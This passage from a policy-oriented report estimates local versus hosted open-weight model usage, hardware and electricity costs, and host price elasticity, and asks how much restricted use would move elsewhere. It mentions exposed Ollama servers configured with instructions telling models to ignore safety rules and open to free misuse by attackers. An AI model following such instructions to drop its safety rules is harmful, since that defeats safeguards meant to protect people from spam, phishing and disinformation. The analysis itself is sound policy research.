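The estimate depends far more on tokens per machine than on any other input, and tokens per machine depend mainly on how many local users run agents. A survey that asked Ollama users only whether they run agents would narrow the estimate more than an exact count of those users. The answer may also go out of date quickly. Jellyfish reports that developers' token use rose by orders of magnitude in the first half of 2026 as they moved to long-running, unsupervised agents.

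The 370 trillion figure is an extreme upper limit for hosted open-weight tokens, because it covers all AI, open and closed. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) takes it from a tracker cited by I/O Fund, which didn't explain how the figure was compiled. The article also reports memory maker SanDisk's estimate of 150 quadrillion tokens for 2026, or about 410 trillion a day. SanDisk based this on the capacity of the world's AI infrastructure and didn't publish its assumptions. Google alone claims about 107 trillion a day, much of it presumably from its closed Gemini models, so the hosted open-weight total must be well below either figure.

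Cached tokens have the second-largest effect. OnlyCFO reports that they make up 88% of agent traffic on the newest models on OpenRouter. If the hosts' 53 trillion tokens include cached tokens at that rate, about 6.4 trillion are new, and the local 0.5 trillion would be 7% of all new tokens. This assumes that all the hosts' traffic comes from agents and that local chat involves no repeated text, so 7% is an upper limit for the worked case.

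Published claims about local use give little to compare with these results. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* gives no share, and Constellation Research's hypothesis that self-hosting will lag is consistent with a hosted majority. The only percentage is the 70–80% that Tunguz gives for his own work. Because he sends complex tasks to Ollama's cloud, the local share of tokens could be small even for him. If he runs three quarters of his tasks locally and a complex task uses 20 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, local models process only 13% of his tokens.

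### Counting people instead of tokens

Unlike a count of people, a token count gives a heavy user far more weight than a light one. In Jellyfish's data, the fifth of developers who spent least used about $3 of tokens in a quarter, while the fifth who spent most averaged $1,822, about 600 times as much.

There is no public count of people who use hosted open models, but the hosts' volume can be converted into an equivalent number of developers. At the median rate of 1.7 million tokens a day each, it would take about 31 million developers to use the hosts' 53 trillion daily tokens. At the 90th-percentile rate, it would take about 4 million. Ten million local users would then be 24% of all users in the first case and 70% in the second, while accounting for about 1% of the tokens.

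Neither percentage is a real estimate of the user share. Many people use both local and hosted models, and much hosted traffic comes from software that no individual directs. For example, Uber and Shopify are customers of Fireworks, and their customers may use an open-weight model without knowing it. Counting those people would make the share who run models locally much smaller. But in judging a restriction, the people who choose a model matter more than the people who use an app built on it, because only the first group can switch to another host or run the model on a laptop.

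Counting only people's requests, and not those of agents, also raises the local share. According to OnlyCFO, agents accounted for 131 trillion of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late September and people for 18 trillion, about 12% of the total. If the same split held at Fireworks and Together AI, people's requests there would come to 6.4 trillion tokens a day, and local chat would be about 7% of all such use. This correction can't be added to the one for cached tokens, because most cached tokens come from agents.

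### Capable models and sensitive uses

Local use is concentrated in small models, so a particular model's local share can be very different from the average. To run GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, Peng and colleagues needed four data-centre GPUs, even for a quantised version with about 465 GB of weights. Almost no personal machine can hold that much, so practically all use of the model is through a host or on a private server. Hosts could therefore refuse most of it, unless private servers process a large share of the model's tokens.

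Local use could be a large share of the total for models small enough to fit on a laptop. If 5% of the hosts' 53 trillion tokens go to these small models, and nearly all local tokens do, the local share of small-model tokens would be 16%. If only 1% of hosted tokens go to small models, the local share would be close to half. The hosts haven't published the percentage of their tokens that goes to small models.

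The uses that a restriction targets may also be more common on local machines, because people whose requests hosts refuse have the most reason to leave. If a local token is *r* times as likely as a hosted one to serve a restricted purpose, the local share of restricted use is

*r* × *L* / (*r* × *L* + *H*)

where *L* is the local volume, 0.5 trillion tokens in the worked case. With *r* at 1, the result is the familiar 0.9%. With *r* at 10 it is 9%, and with *r* at 100 it is 49%.

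There is very little evidence for the size of *r*. SentinelLABS found 201 exposed Ollama machines, about one in 870 of those it recorded, with standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. It treats this number as a minimum because it could read only the instructions that the machines revealed. Those instructions don't prove harmful use, since people also remove refusals for fiction and roleplay. There is no comparable count for hosted models.

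The reach of hosts' restrictions also depends on how capable a model the restricted use needs. SentinelLABS lists spam, phishing and disinformation as uses that depend on volume, and a small model can probably write passable text for all of them. Restricting these uses would not stop most people willing to install Ollama. Harder tasks may need a model that only a server can run, as when Hugging Face's security team used GLM-5.2 to analyse its attack logs.

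Some people can use a model without a host or a suitable machine of their own. The exposed Ollama installations often have no password, and SentinelLABS warns that an attacker can send work to them for free while the owner pays for the electricity. More than 48% of the machines advertise tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. The owner could close the connection, but may not know that anyone else is using the machine.

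## What can a personal machine run, how fast and at what cost?

A user who wants to stop using a host needs a machine that can hold the model. An ordinary laptop can run a model of about 8 billion parameters. A gaming PC or a well-equipped Mac can run one of about 30 billion, which by August 2026 was enough for some serious coding work. The largest open-weight models still need a server. Running a model at home rarely saves much money, because hosts charge roughly what the electricity alone would cost.

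### Fitting the model in memory

A model has to sit in memory to run at a useful speed. The space its weights take up is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and quantisation stores them with fewer. The table gives the resulting sizes in gigabytes.

| Parameters | Example | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
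| 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 billion | Muse Glimmer-30B | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 117 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 234 | 117 | 59 | 29 |
| 284 billion | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 568 | 284 | 142 | 71 |
| 1.05 trillion | Mistral Large 4 | 2,100 | 1,050 | 525 | 263 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated what size of model fits on a gaming card. It uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit models, slightly above the theoretical 0.5. The card also has to hold about 2 GB of software overhead and a cache of the conversation so far, which takes about 6.6 GB for 8,000 tokens. On these assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory, can run a model of about 27 billion parameters, and the RTX 5090, with 32 GB, one of about 40 billion.

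The cache grows as the conversation gets longer. Epoch estimates that 20,000 tokens need 15 GB, which would cut the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters. But StorageReview (2026), a hardware review site, cites a test in which the same card ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a context of 262,000 tokens, although the weights alone take about 21 GB. If that is right, newer models need far less cache per token than the Llama-style design Epoch assumed, and Epoch's limits are now too low.

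Macs avoid the small memory of gaming cards because their processor and graphics chip share one pool, called unified memory. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, StorageReview recommends 16 GB of graphics memory or 32 GB of unified memory. It recommends 24–32 GB of graphics memory or 48 GB of unified memory for models of around 30 billion parameters, and 96–128 GB of unified memory for those above 100 billion.

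Quantisation reduces accuracy somewhat. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on three sets of reasoning questions and found that accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points at each step. On one set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5% at 16 bits to 49.0% at 4 bits. This was still slightly above the 16-bit Qwen3-4B, which scored 48.5% and needs more memory (8 GB against 7 GB). For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at fewer bits is therefore usually the better choice.

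The limit of this compression is less clear. StorageReview treats 4 bits per weight as the practical minimum because, below that, a model's tool calling breaks down before its prose gets noticeably worse. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, accepts a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that stores most weights at about 2 bits and the most sensitive ones at 8. This fits 284 billion parameters into 80.8 GB, small enough for a top MacBook Pro. But the article lists the full-precision model's benchmark score and gives no measurement of the compressed version.

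### Speed depends on memory bandwidth

To write one token, the processor has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. For many local workloads this takes longer than the arithmetic, as Lee, Li and Widder (2026) explain in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, a study of how llama.cpp developed. The upper limit on writing speed is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

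Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 GB from memory a second. To run a model of 70 billion parameters at 4 bits, it must read about 40 GB for each token, which limits its speed to just under 14 tokens a second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12 in practice.

That example is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts, and a small part of the model picks a few experts for each token. The machine must keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may need different ones, but it reads only the chosen ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, so the M4 Max reads under 3 GB per token and can generate at most about 200 tokens a second. The article reports 40 to 60, presumably because arithmetic and reading the cache take more of the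 time once reading the weights is no longer the bottleneck.

This design also makes some very large models fast enough for one user. If a model uses 49 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters per token, the machine reads 24.5 GB per token at 4 bits per parameter. With 800 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it could write at most about 33 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. But at Epoch's 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 567 GB, more than the 512 GB of memory in the largest Mac Studio in the tests described next.

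*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) tested very large quantised models on that Mac, including a 3-bit version of Kimi K2.5. Kimi averaged 150 seconds per query and passed 76% of the tests, while three closed models in the cloud took 17 to 51 seconds and passed 83–89%. The other local models, GLM-5 and two versions of DeepSeek V3.2, were slower than Kimi and passed 53–67%. An enthusiast can run these models, but waiting about three minutes per answer makes them impractical for most work.

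Phones are much slower. The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory and 60 GB/s of bandwidth, about a ninth of the M4 Max's. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that it took 37 seconds per query with a 4-bit Qwen3-4B, while the M4 Max took 3.5 seconds. This roughly tenfold difference in speed is close to the difference in bandwidth.

Long inputs slow personal machines. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, writing speed on recent Macs falls by 30–50% once the context passes about 10,000 tokens. The machine must also process the whole input before it writes anything, and this step depends more on arithmetic speed, where data-centre chips are far ahead. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.5 as an agent on 80 command-line tasks. The quantised copy on an M4 Max solved 37.5% of them, and the full-precision copy on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips solved 39.7%. The difference is well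 within the margin of error, but the Mac took about eleven times as long.

### What the electricity costs

The electricity needed to write a million tokens is

kilowatt-hours = watts / (3.6 × tokens per second)

A machine that draws 300 watts and writes 30 tokens a second takes over nine hours to write a million tokens and needs about 2.8 kWh. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) uses a price of $0.13 per kWh, the average for Finnish households in September 2025. At that price, the electricity costs about 36 cents. At 30 cents per kWh, it costs 83 cents.

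The result depends heavily on speed. The table assumes 300 watts throughout, although a top gaming card can draw considerably more. The speed for the 8-billion-parameter model is an assumption, set somewhat below its theoretical limit of about 136 tokens a second. The other speeds come from the reported ranges.

| Model and machine | Tokens a second | kWh per million tokens | Electricity at $0.13 per kWh |
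|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 70B on an M4 Max | 10 | 8.3 | $1.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b on an M4 Max | 50 | 1.7 | $0.22 |
| Dense 8B on an M4 Max | 100 | 0.8 | $0.11 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an RTX 5090 | 170 | 0.5 | $0.06 |

*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running models on discarded GPUs, lists Together AI's prices as $0.10 per million tokens for 8-billion-parameter models and $0.88 for 70-billion-parameter models. These prices are very close to the electricity costs of the dense models in the table. Hosts can evidently profit at these prices, since the study estimates that even old V100 data-centre chips would be profitable.

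Those costs are for writing tokens, but most tokens are input, which is cheaper to process. Under the earlier assumptions about a laptop (94% input, most of it repeated), a million tokens would take 42 minutes. At 300 watts, that uses 0.21 kWh, or 2.7 cents of electricity. Customers on OpenRouter paid DeepSeek and DeepInfra about 1.1 to 1.3 cents per million tokens of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, input and output together. The mix of tokens isn't identical, but a host can apparently charge less than the laptop owner pays for power, even for a model that probably wouldn't fit on the laptop.

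### Why a host is cheaper per token

Hosts process many users' requests together, which engineers call batching. The chip reads the weights once to generate the next token of every request in the batch. Each reading might serve 64 users on a server, but it serves only one on a laptop.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect of batching on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip. Going from one request at a time to 64 raised the chip's power from 255 to 883 watts, but it finished about 41 times as many queries per second, so the energy per query for Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. For gpt-oss-120b, energy per query fell nearly twentyfold. Even without batching, the B200 was about 2.3 times as energy-efficient as the M4 Max on Qwen3-8B, so with a full batch it uses roughly a twenty-seventh of the Mac's energy per query.

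The same paper reports that sending easy queries to small models on Macs, and the rest to a large cloud model, would cut energy use and cost by 60–80%. This is consistent with the batching result because the saving comes mainly from using a smaller model, and a host could save more by running that model in batches.

A private server can also batch requests if enough colleagues use it. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the electricity cost of API-style work on gaming cards at $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens. At 13 cents per kWh and 300 watts, even the upper figure implies over 2,000 tokens a second, which a card can only reach by serving many requests at once. For long documents of 32,000 tokens, the cost rises to $0.14 per million tokens.

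### Paying for the machine

Someone who already owns a suitable machine pays only for electricity. Someone who buys one to replace a host needs the savings to cover its price, which takes

days to break even = hardware cost / (daily API bill − daily electricity cost)

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* finds that an RTX 5090 takes 8,772 days (24 years) to pay for itself at one million tokens a day. The time falls in proportion to volume, so it would take about 14 years for the median developer in Jellyfish's data, who uses 1.7 million tokens a day, and just under two for the developer at the 90th percentile, who uses 12.7 million. These figures assume the paper's low electricity costs, which one person working alone would not get.

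The case for owning hardware is better for an organisation that can keep a large server busy. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that running models on an owned server with eight Nvidia B300 chips was 2 to 26 times cheaper than using the same models through the cloud. Running one set of test questions on Qwen3-235B cost $92.07 through the cloud and $6.85 on the server. Mixture-of-experts models gained the most from the server's efficiency, while the gains for dense models depended more on the cloud price. These multiples probably assume a busy machine. The advantage can disappear, as it did in Pegatron's trial, where GLM on reserved GPUs cost more than Claude.

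Local machines can also suit small, repetitive tasks. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* tested a small model that classified sensor readings on a laptop graphics chip drawing 80 watts. Processing 100,000 readings a day cost about 6 cents in electricity, while GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, would have cost $32.10 at list price. Each reading needed only about 400 input tokens and one output token. Most of the gap comes from comparing a very small model with a more expensive closed one, and a comparison with a hosted open model would narrow it.

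*AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, argues that rising prices for coding assistants are pushing developers towards local models. On some GitHub Copilot plans, the multiplier for using Claude Opus rose from 3 to 27 in June 2026. The author discloses working on llamafile, a tool for running models locally. But higher prices for closed models are equally a reason to use hosted open ones. Over a longer period prices have fallen, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a more than tenfold drop in the price of a given level of performance between April 2023 and March 2025. If that continues, a graphics card bought to save money will save less than current prices suggest.

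### How good are the models that fit?

Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to the top scores in each group and measured how many months separated the lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, difficult exam questions across many subjects | 7.3 months |
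| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

The data end in August 2025, so they include no 2026 models. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, which would make the real lag longer. *How far behind are open models?* found open models of all sizes 4–6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. If models on gaming cards also lagged four months more on private benchmarks, the three lags based on tests would rise to about 10 or 11 months, close to the LM Arena figure. A lag of about a year is therefore a safer assumption than six months. Epoch AI puts open models of any size an average of four months behind since January 2026.

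Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI tested how many everyday requests a small model could handle, which a lag in months doesn't show. They ran more than 20 local models, defined as those using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on about a million queries. Half were real ChatGPT prompts and nearly all the rest were reasoning questions. For the chat prompts, a language model compared each answer with that of the much larger Qwen3-235B, and a win or a tie counted as a success. For the other questions, the answer had to be correct.

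At least one of 20 local models succeeded on 88.7% of the queries. This figure, often quoted as what local models can do, assumes that the user always picks the right model for each query. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on about 71%, and Qwen3-14B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, on about 60%. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of chat prompts but only 64.9% of general reasoning questions.

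The study also found that the share of queries the best local model could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Part of the last rise comes from using a bigger machine, since the 2025 model, gpt-oss-120b, needs about 63 GB of memory and the 2024 model, Llama-3.1-8B, needs 4 GB at 4 bits. But gpt-oss-20b needs only about 11 GB and averaged 66.7% across the four test sets, compared with 72.0% for gpt-oss-120b, so most of the improvement is available on an ordinary machine.

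These are shares of single questions, not of tokens, and most tokens now come from agents. People's own requests made up about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in late September 2026, so even if local models could handle 88.7% of those tokens, that would be only about 11% of the total. How much hosted use could move to local models therefore depends mostly on how much agent use could move.

### Coding and agents in 2026

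Models of about 30 billion parameters improved quickly at agent work during 2026. In April, Alibaba Cloud released Qwen3.6-27B and claimed that it beat its older Qwen3.5-397B on every major coding benchmark, though the margin on SWE-bench Verified was one point (77.2 to 76.2). At 4 bits, the older model needs about 200 GB of memory and the newer one about 15 GB.

In August, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B with the scores below. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, SWE-bench Pro on changes to existing software, and NL2Repo-Bench on writing a whole code repository.

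| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 63.4 | 51.7 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 53.5 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 42.3 | 36.2 | Not given | 47.6 |

Opus 4.6 is a closed model from February 2026, so on these scores a model that fits on a gaming card was about six months behind a leading closed one. The scores are Alibaba's own, including those for its competitors. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* advises caution about the margins but notes that Alibaba published its test settings. Oddly, the small model beats Opus 4.6 by eight points on one coding test and trails it by about five on the other two, which tuning for the benchmark could explain. A 4-bit copy on a home machine would probably score somewhat lower.

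StorageReview is more cautious. It considers local models equal to cloud models for bounded tasks such as chat, summaries, questions about a document and single-file code, but sees a real gap on long agent tasks. Some failures come from the software around the model. By default, Ollama keeps only 4,096 tokens of context and drops the rest without warning, while the coding agent OpenHands needs at least 22,000. Some local models also stop producing valid tool calls when an agent offers them more than five or six tools. Users can fix these problems, but with hosted services they usually don't have to.

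### Which uses could move

The table combines these limits to show what a machine could run at an acceptable speed, whether or not its owner would set it up.

| Hosted use | Smallest practical machine | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, tagging and short summaries | Ordinary laptop, 16 GB | Few |
| Everyday chat and roleplay | Laptop with 32 GB | Long conversations, harder questions |
| Coding with short agent sessions | Gaming card with 24–32 GB, or a Mac with 48–64 GB | Speed on long inputs, setup |
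| Agents that work for hours | Workstation with 96–128 GB, for some tasks | Weaker models, about a tenth of a server's speed |
| Any use that needs the largest open models, such as GLM-5.2 | Server with several data-centre GPUs | Memory |
| Products that serve thousands of people | Server | Batching and reliability |

The closest evidence on roleplay, the main use of open models on OpenRouter in 2025, comes from tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues. At least one local model matched or beat the reference on 98.7% of the chat prompts in the arts and entertainment category. Those were single prompts, so a long story that the model has to remember would be harder. Most roleplay could still probably move to a good laptop, but most agent work, the largest and fastest-growing part of hosted use, could not.

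This boundary is moving towards smaller machines. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the Artificial Analysis index score of the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB and its memory bandwidth grew by only about half. The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10.

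The memory needed for a given score is a better measure. In October 2025, the best local model was gpt-oss-120b, which scored 33 and took up 63 GB. By May 2026, Gemma 4 26B scored 31 in 14 GB, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 46 in 15 GB. In about seven months, a capability that had needed a workstation could run on a gaming card. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that rising memory prices could slow this down. Otherwise, if a host restricts a capability today, its customers may be able to run it on their own machines within a year or so.

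## Where does usage go when a host drops, restricts or reprices a model?

When one host raises its price for an open-weight model or stops offering it, most of the use probably moves to other hosts. Router data support this fairly well, though mostly for customers who already use routers. There is much less evidence about moves to personal machines, and no study seems to have tracked users who make that move.

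### When one host changes its price

The best estimate comes from Demirer and colleagues, who measured the price elasticity of a host's token volume on OpenRouter, which is the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. Each of their 32,539 observations is one host's volume for one open model on one day in 2025. They left out closed models because hosts of the same closed model charge nearly identical prices. Weighted by tokens, 10.5% of open-model prices changed in a given week, against 0.9% of closed-model prices.

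The equation they estimated is roughly

log(tokens) = *β* × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length + model-and-day effect + model-and-host effect

where *β* is the elasticity. The model-and-day effect removes anything that affects every host of a model on the same day, such as a surge after its release. The model-and-host effect removes lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation. *β* then depends on whether a host's volume rises or falls, relative to other hosts of the same model, when its relative price changes. Simpler versions of the equation control for less.

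| What the estimate controls for, besides performance | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Day | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| Day and model | −1.08 | 0.19 |
| Model on each day, and host of each model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

On the last estimate, a host that raises its price by 10% loses about 10% of its tokens for that model. If the same elasticity held for a doubling of the price, it would lose 54% of them (between 38% and 66%, allowing for statistical error). Small daily changes may not predict the effect of a change that large.

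A host might also cut its price because it is losing customers. A low price would then coincide with low use, making customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Estimates of the effect of speed have a similar problem, because heavy use slows a host down. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully remove this bias, but leaving the performance measures out of the equation barely changes the result.

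The estimate also seems too low because of the markup it implies. A host facing an elasticity of size *e* maximises its profit by charging *e* / (*e* − 1) times its cost, which at 1.11 is about ten times cost. That seems far too high for a market where dozens of companies can sell the same weights. Customers probably respond more strongly to a lasting price difference than to a daily one.

Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than its customers. Users can name a host or let OpenRouter choose one, and Nagle and Yue note that by default it spreads requests among a model's hosts based on price. Usage can therefore move between hosts without any customer noticing. A company that contracts directly with Fireworks gets no automatic switch, and the hosts' own totals suggest that most hosted traffic doesn't pass through a router.

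The estimate can't show what would happen if every host raised its price, because the model-and-day effect absorbs any change that all hosts share. Demirer and colleagues expect total demand to respond much less than demand at one host. If they are right, most of the tokens a host loses by raising its price go to its competitors.

Aubakirova and colleagues found a much smaller effect of price when they compared different models, both open and closed. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, while the elasticity of −1.11 implies about 12% more. Their comparison doesn't control for quality, and better models tend to cost more, so it understates the effect of price. But the gap is large enough to suggest that users change hosts more readily than they change models.

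### DeepSeek's own service lost share, then recovered

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and sold access very cheaply. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, used OpenRouter's data to see which companies ran R1 and DeepSeek's V3 over the following months. By early July, use of the two models at other hosts had grown nearly twentyfold, while DeepSeek's own share of the tokens had fallen every month.

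They attribute this to service quality. DeepSeek processed very large batches of requests together, which saved chips for its research but made users wait many seconds for an answer to begin. In May 2025, Microsoft's Azure charged about 2.5 times as much but started answering 25 seconds sooner. DeepSeek also limited the context (the text a model can consider at once) to 64,000 tokens, while Lambda and Nebius offered more than 2.5 times as much context for the same price. A longer context matters for coding, where the model may have to read a large part of a program.

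Other hosts' twentyfold growth started from a low base when R1 came out, and many of their users may never have used DeepSeek's own API, so the growth doesn't mean that existing customers left DeepSeek. The data also exclude anyone who bought directly from DeepSeek. Still, the case shows that a developer can publish a popular model and quickly lose most of the router traffic for it to other hosts.

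In 2026 DeepSeek did better as a host. Among the five hosts of V4.1 Flash that Vantage counted, DeepSeek had the lowest input price and most of the tokens. Its share of Vercel's traffic also grew quickly. These figures cover newer models and, in Vantage's case, a single day, so they don't continue the 2025 series. But they suggest that users will also move back to a developer if its service becomes cheap enough.

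### Customers stay with models more than with hosts

Demirer and colleagues also looked at Azure customer records, which show the models each firm used. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter to nearly half. Most of those firms still used one model for over 90% of their usage, although a substantial minority used a second for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. The records cover one cloud that sold mainly OpenAI's models, so a firm that also used Claude on Amazon would appear to use only one model.

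A firm that has built its product around one open model has a strong reason to leave a host that drops the model. If every host drops it, the firm has a reason to run the model itself.

Customers change models, but often to another from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other events in the same weeks could have contributed to the changes.

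Aubakirova and colleagues measured how many users came back to a model in later months. The groups that stayed longest, early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, kept about 40% of their members after five months, and most groups shrank faster. Unusually, in some DeepSeek groups, users who had stopped came back two or three months later. The researchers think these users tried alternatives and decided that DeepSeek suited them better, but a change in price or in an application's default model could produce the same pattern.

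Older models also keep some of their users. In the AI Ping sample from late 2025, Li and colleagues found requests still going to Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models were out, and DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 had not fully displaced V3 and R1. One plausible reason is that a company has already tuned and tested its prompts on the older version. Li and colleagues don't claim that these requests prove inertia, which would take data on the same customers before and after each release, but they warn that removing an old model can affect more traffic than its age suggests.

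Nagle and Yue found evidence that a better, cheaper model isn't enough to make people switch. In July 2025, open models on OpenRouter had 63–88% less use than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. Qwen3-235B, for example, beat GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (75% to 67%) and coding problems (52% to 46%) at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 had orders of magnitude more use. When Nagle and Yue simulated moving all use of closed models to open ones wherever the open model was better and cheaper, average prices fell by about 70% and average benchmark scores rose by 14%.

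The comparison assumes that benchmarks measure what customers need, but benchmarks may miss reliability, style or safety. Users may also not have switched because of the work of rewriting prompts, caution about smaller suppliers, or the mistaken belief that a Chinese model sends data to China even when an American company hosts it. Nagle and Yue can't tell how much each reason contributes. These users passed up large savings on a router, where changing models takes little effort, considerably less than switching to a model on a laptop.

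### What a change of host could gain or cost

Li and colleagues estimated what AI Ping's customers could save by changing hosts. About 1.5 million requests for Qwen3-32B cost 7,355 yuan at the developer's official price and 4,577 yuan, or 37.8% less, when the researchers' router chose a host for each request. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing about a million requests raised the average output speed by roughly 90%.

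The saving is large in percentage terms, but it comes to 2,778 yuan (around $390), or 26 cents per thousand requests. A company with this volume might reasonably decide that testing other hosts would cost more in engineering time. The estimate also comes from a company that sells routing, and it doesn't include a check of whether the cheaper hosts' answers were as good.

That omission matters because hosts of the same model can perform very differently. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares several hosts per model on the same tasks and reports prices up to 8.8 times apart, delays up to 68 times apart, and accuracy gaps of tens of percentage points on harder tasks. More expensive hosts tended to respond faster (a correlation of −0.61 between price and delay), but price had almost no correlation with accuracy (+0.05). Customers therefore can't judge a host's accuracy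 by its price and have to test it.

Software compatibility further limits the choice of hosts. Li and colleagues tested whether 18 hosts accept requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their APIs. On average, a model was available in OpenAI's format from 12.2 hosts and in Anthropic's from 3.6. An application written for Anthropic's format may therefore have few hosts to switch to, even when many list its model.

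Automatic switching also depends on the application detecting the failure. Some hosts in the sample reported success but returned an empty answer or an error message. If a host refused a prompt in this way, the customer's software might treat the refusal as a normal answer and never try another host.

### When a model disappears

Customers have less choice when a host drops a model than when it raises the price. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, compares a model's retirement with the withdrawal of an ordinary software component. Java developers largely ignore warnings that a component is being withdrawn and never update most of the affected code, because the old component still works. When a hosted model shuts down, every request to it fails from that day, so the customer must act.

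Cloud providers often withdraw closed models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a roughly twelve-month cycle in which a provider withdraws a model and every product built on it has to move to another. The replacement must keep the quality that existing customers expect and be fast enough in each region without costing much more. It can score higher on benchmarks and still fail on some requests that the old model handled correctly, so companies need to test it on their own work.

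With an open-weight model, the customer can also keep the same model and switch hosts. This avoids most of the testing, but not all, because hosts can differ in accuracy. It works only if another host offers the model, and many open models on OpenRouter have just one host.

People who use a model for conversation may care more than companies do about keeping it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines Keep4o, a campaign by ChatGPT users to keep GPT-4o, and argues that habits built around one model may not carry over to a substitute that does the same job. It also cites a 2024 study of Soulmate AI, a companion app that closed, in which some users described the loss as a death. Roleplay was the largest use of open models on OpenRouter in 2025, and many roleplay users may be similarly attached to their models. That would give them a strong reason to follow a model to another host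 or, if it is small enough, run it on their own machine.

### Evidence of moves to local machines

A few recent events could have shown how many people move to local models when a hosted service gets worse, but the published accounts don't include the necessary data.

Mozilla.ai cites the June 2026 price rise on some GitHub Copilot plans as a reason for developers to turn to local models. Ollama's growth in the first half of the year fits that argument, but it has published no monthly figures that would show whether growth sped up in June. Developers who left Copilot could also have moved to a hosted open model, including one on Ollama's own cloud.

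China is a longer-running example, because American laboratories block users there. Zhou and colleagues point out that Chinese use is poorly tracked. Even so, hosted use there has grown very quickly, mostly at a few domestic clouds. People who couldn't use ChatGPT evidently had domestic hosts to turn to, so the block is weak evidence of what they would do with no host available.

Changes among the hosts haven't produced better data on where usage goes. Published accounts of Cloudflare's purchase of Replicate don't show whether any customers left. OpenRouter's token counts recorded Tencent's sudden fall there, but they can't show whether its users changed hosts, stopped, or installed a model on their own machines.

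The clearest case of a refusal causing a move is Hugging Face's security team, which turned to GLM-5.2 after commercial APIs blocked its attack logs. That was one highly skilled team under pressure, so its move doesn't show what ordinary customers would do. *When the Model Retires* cites LlamaDuo, a method for replacing a hosted model with a small local one, but the method's existence doesn't show how many people use it.

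### How much restricted use would continue?

Leakage is the share of restricted use that continues at other hosts or on machines that users control. If a host starts refusing a type of request that users were sending a million times a day, and 800,000 of those requests a day continue elsewhere, leakage is 80% and the restriction has prevented the other 20%. Use that continues with a different model also counts if it serves the same restricted purpose.

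Leakage has two parts. If *h* is the share of restricted use that moves to another host and *s* is the share of the remainder that moves to personal machines or private servers, then

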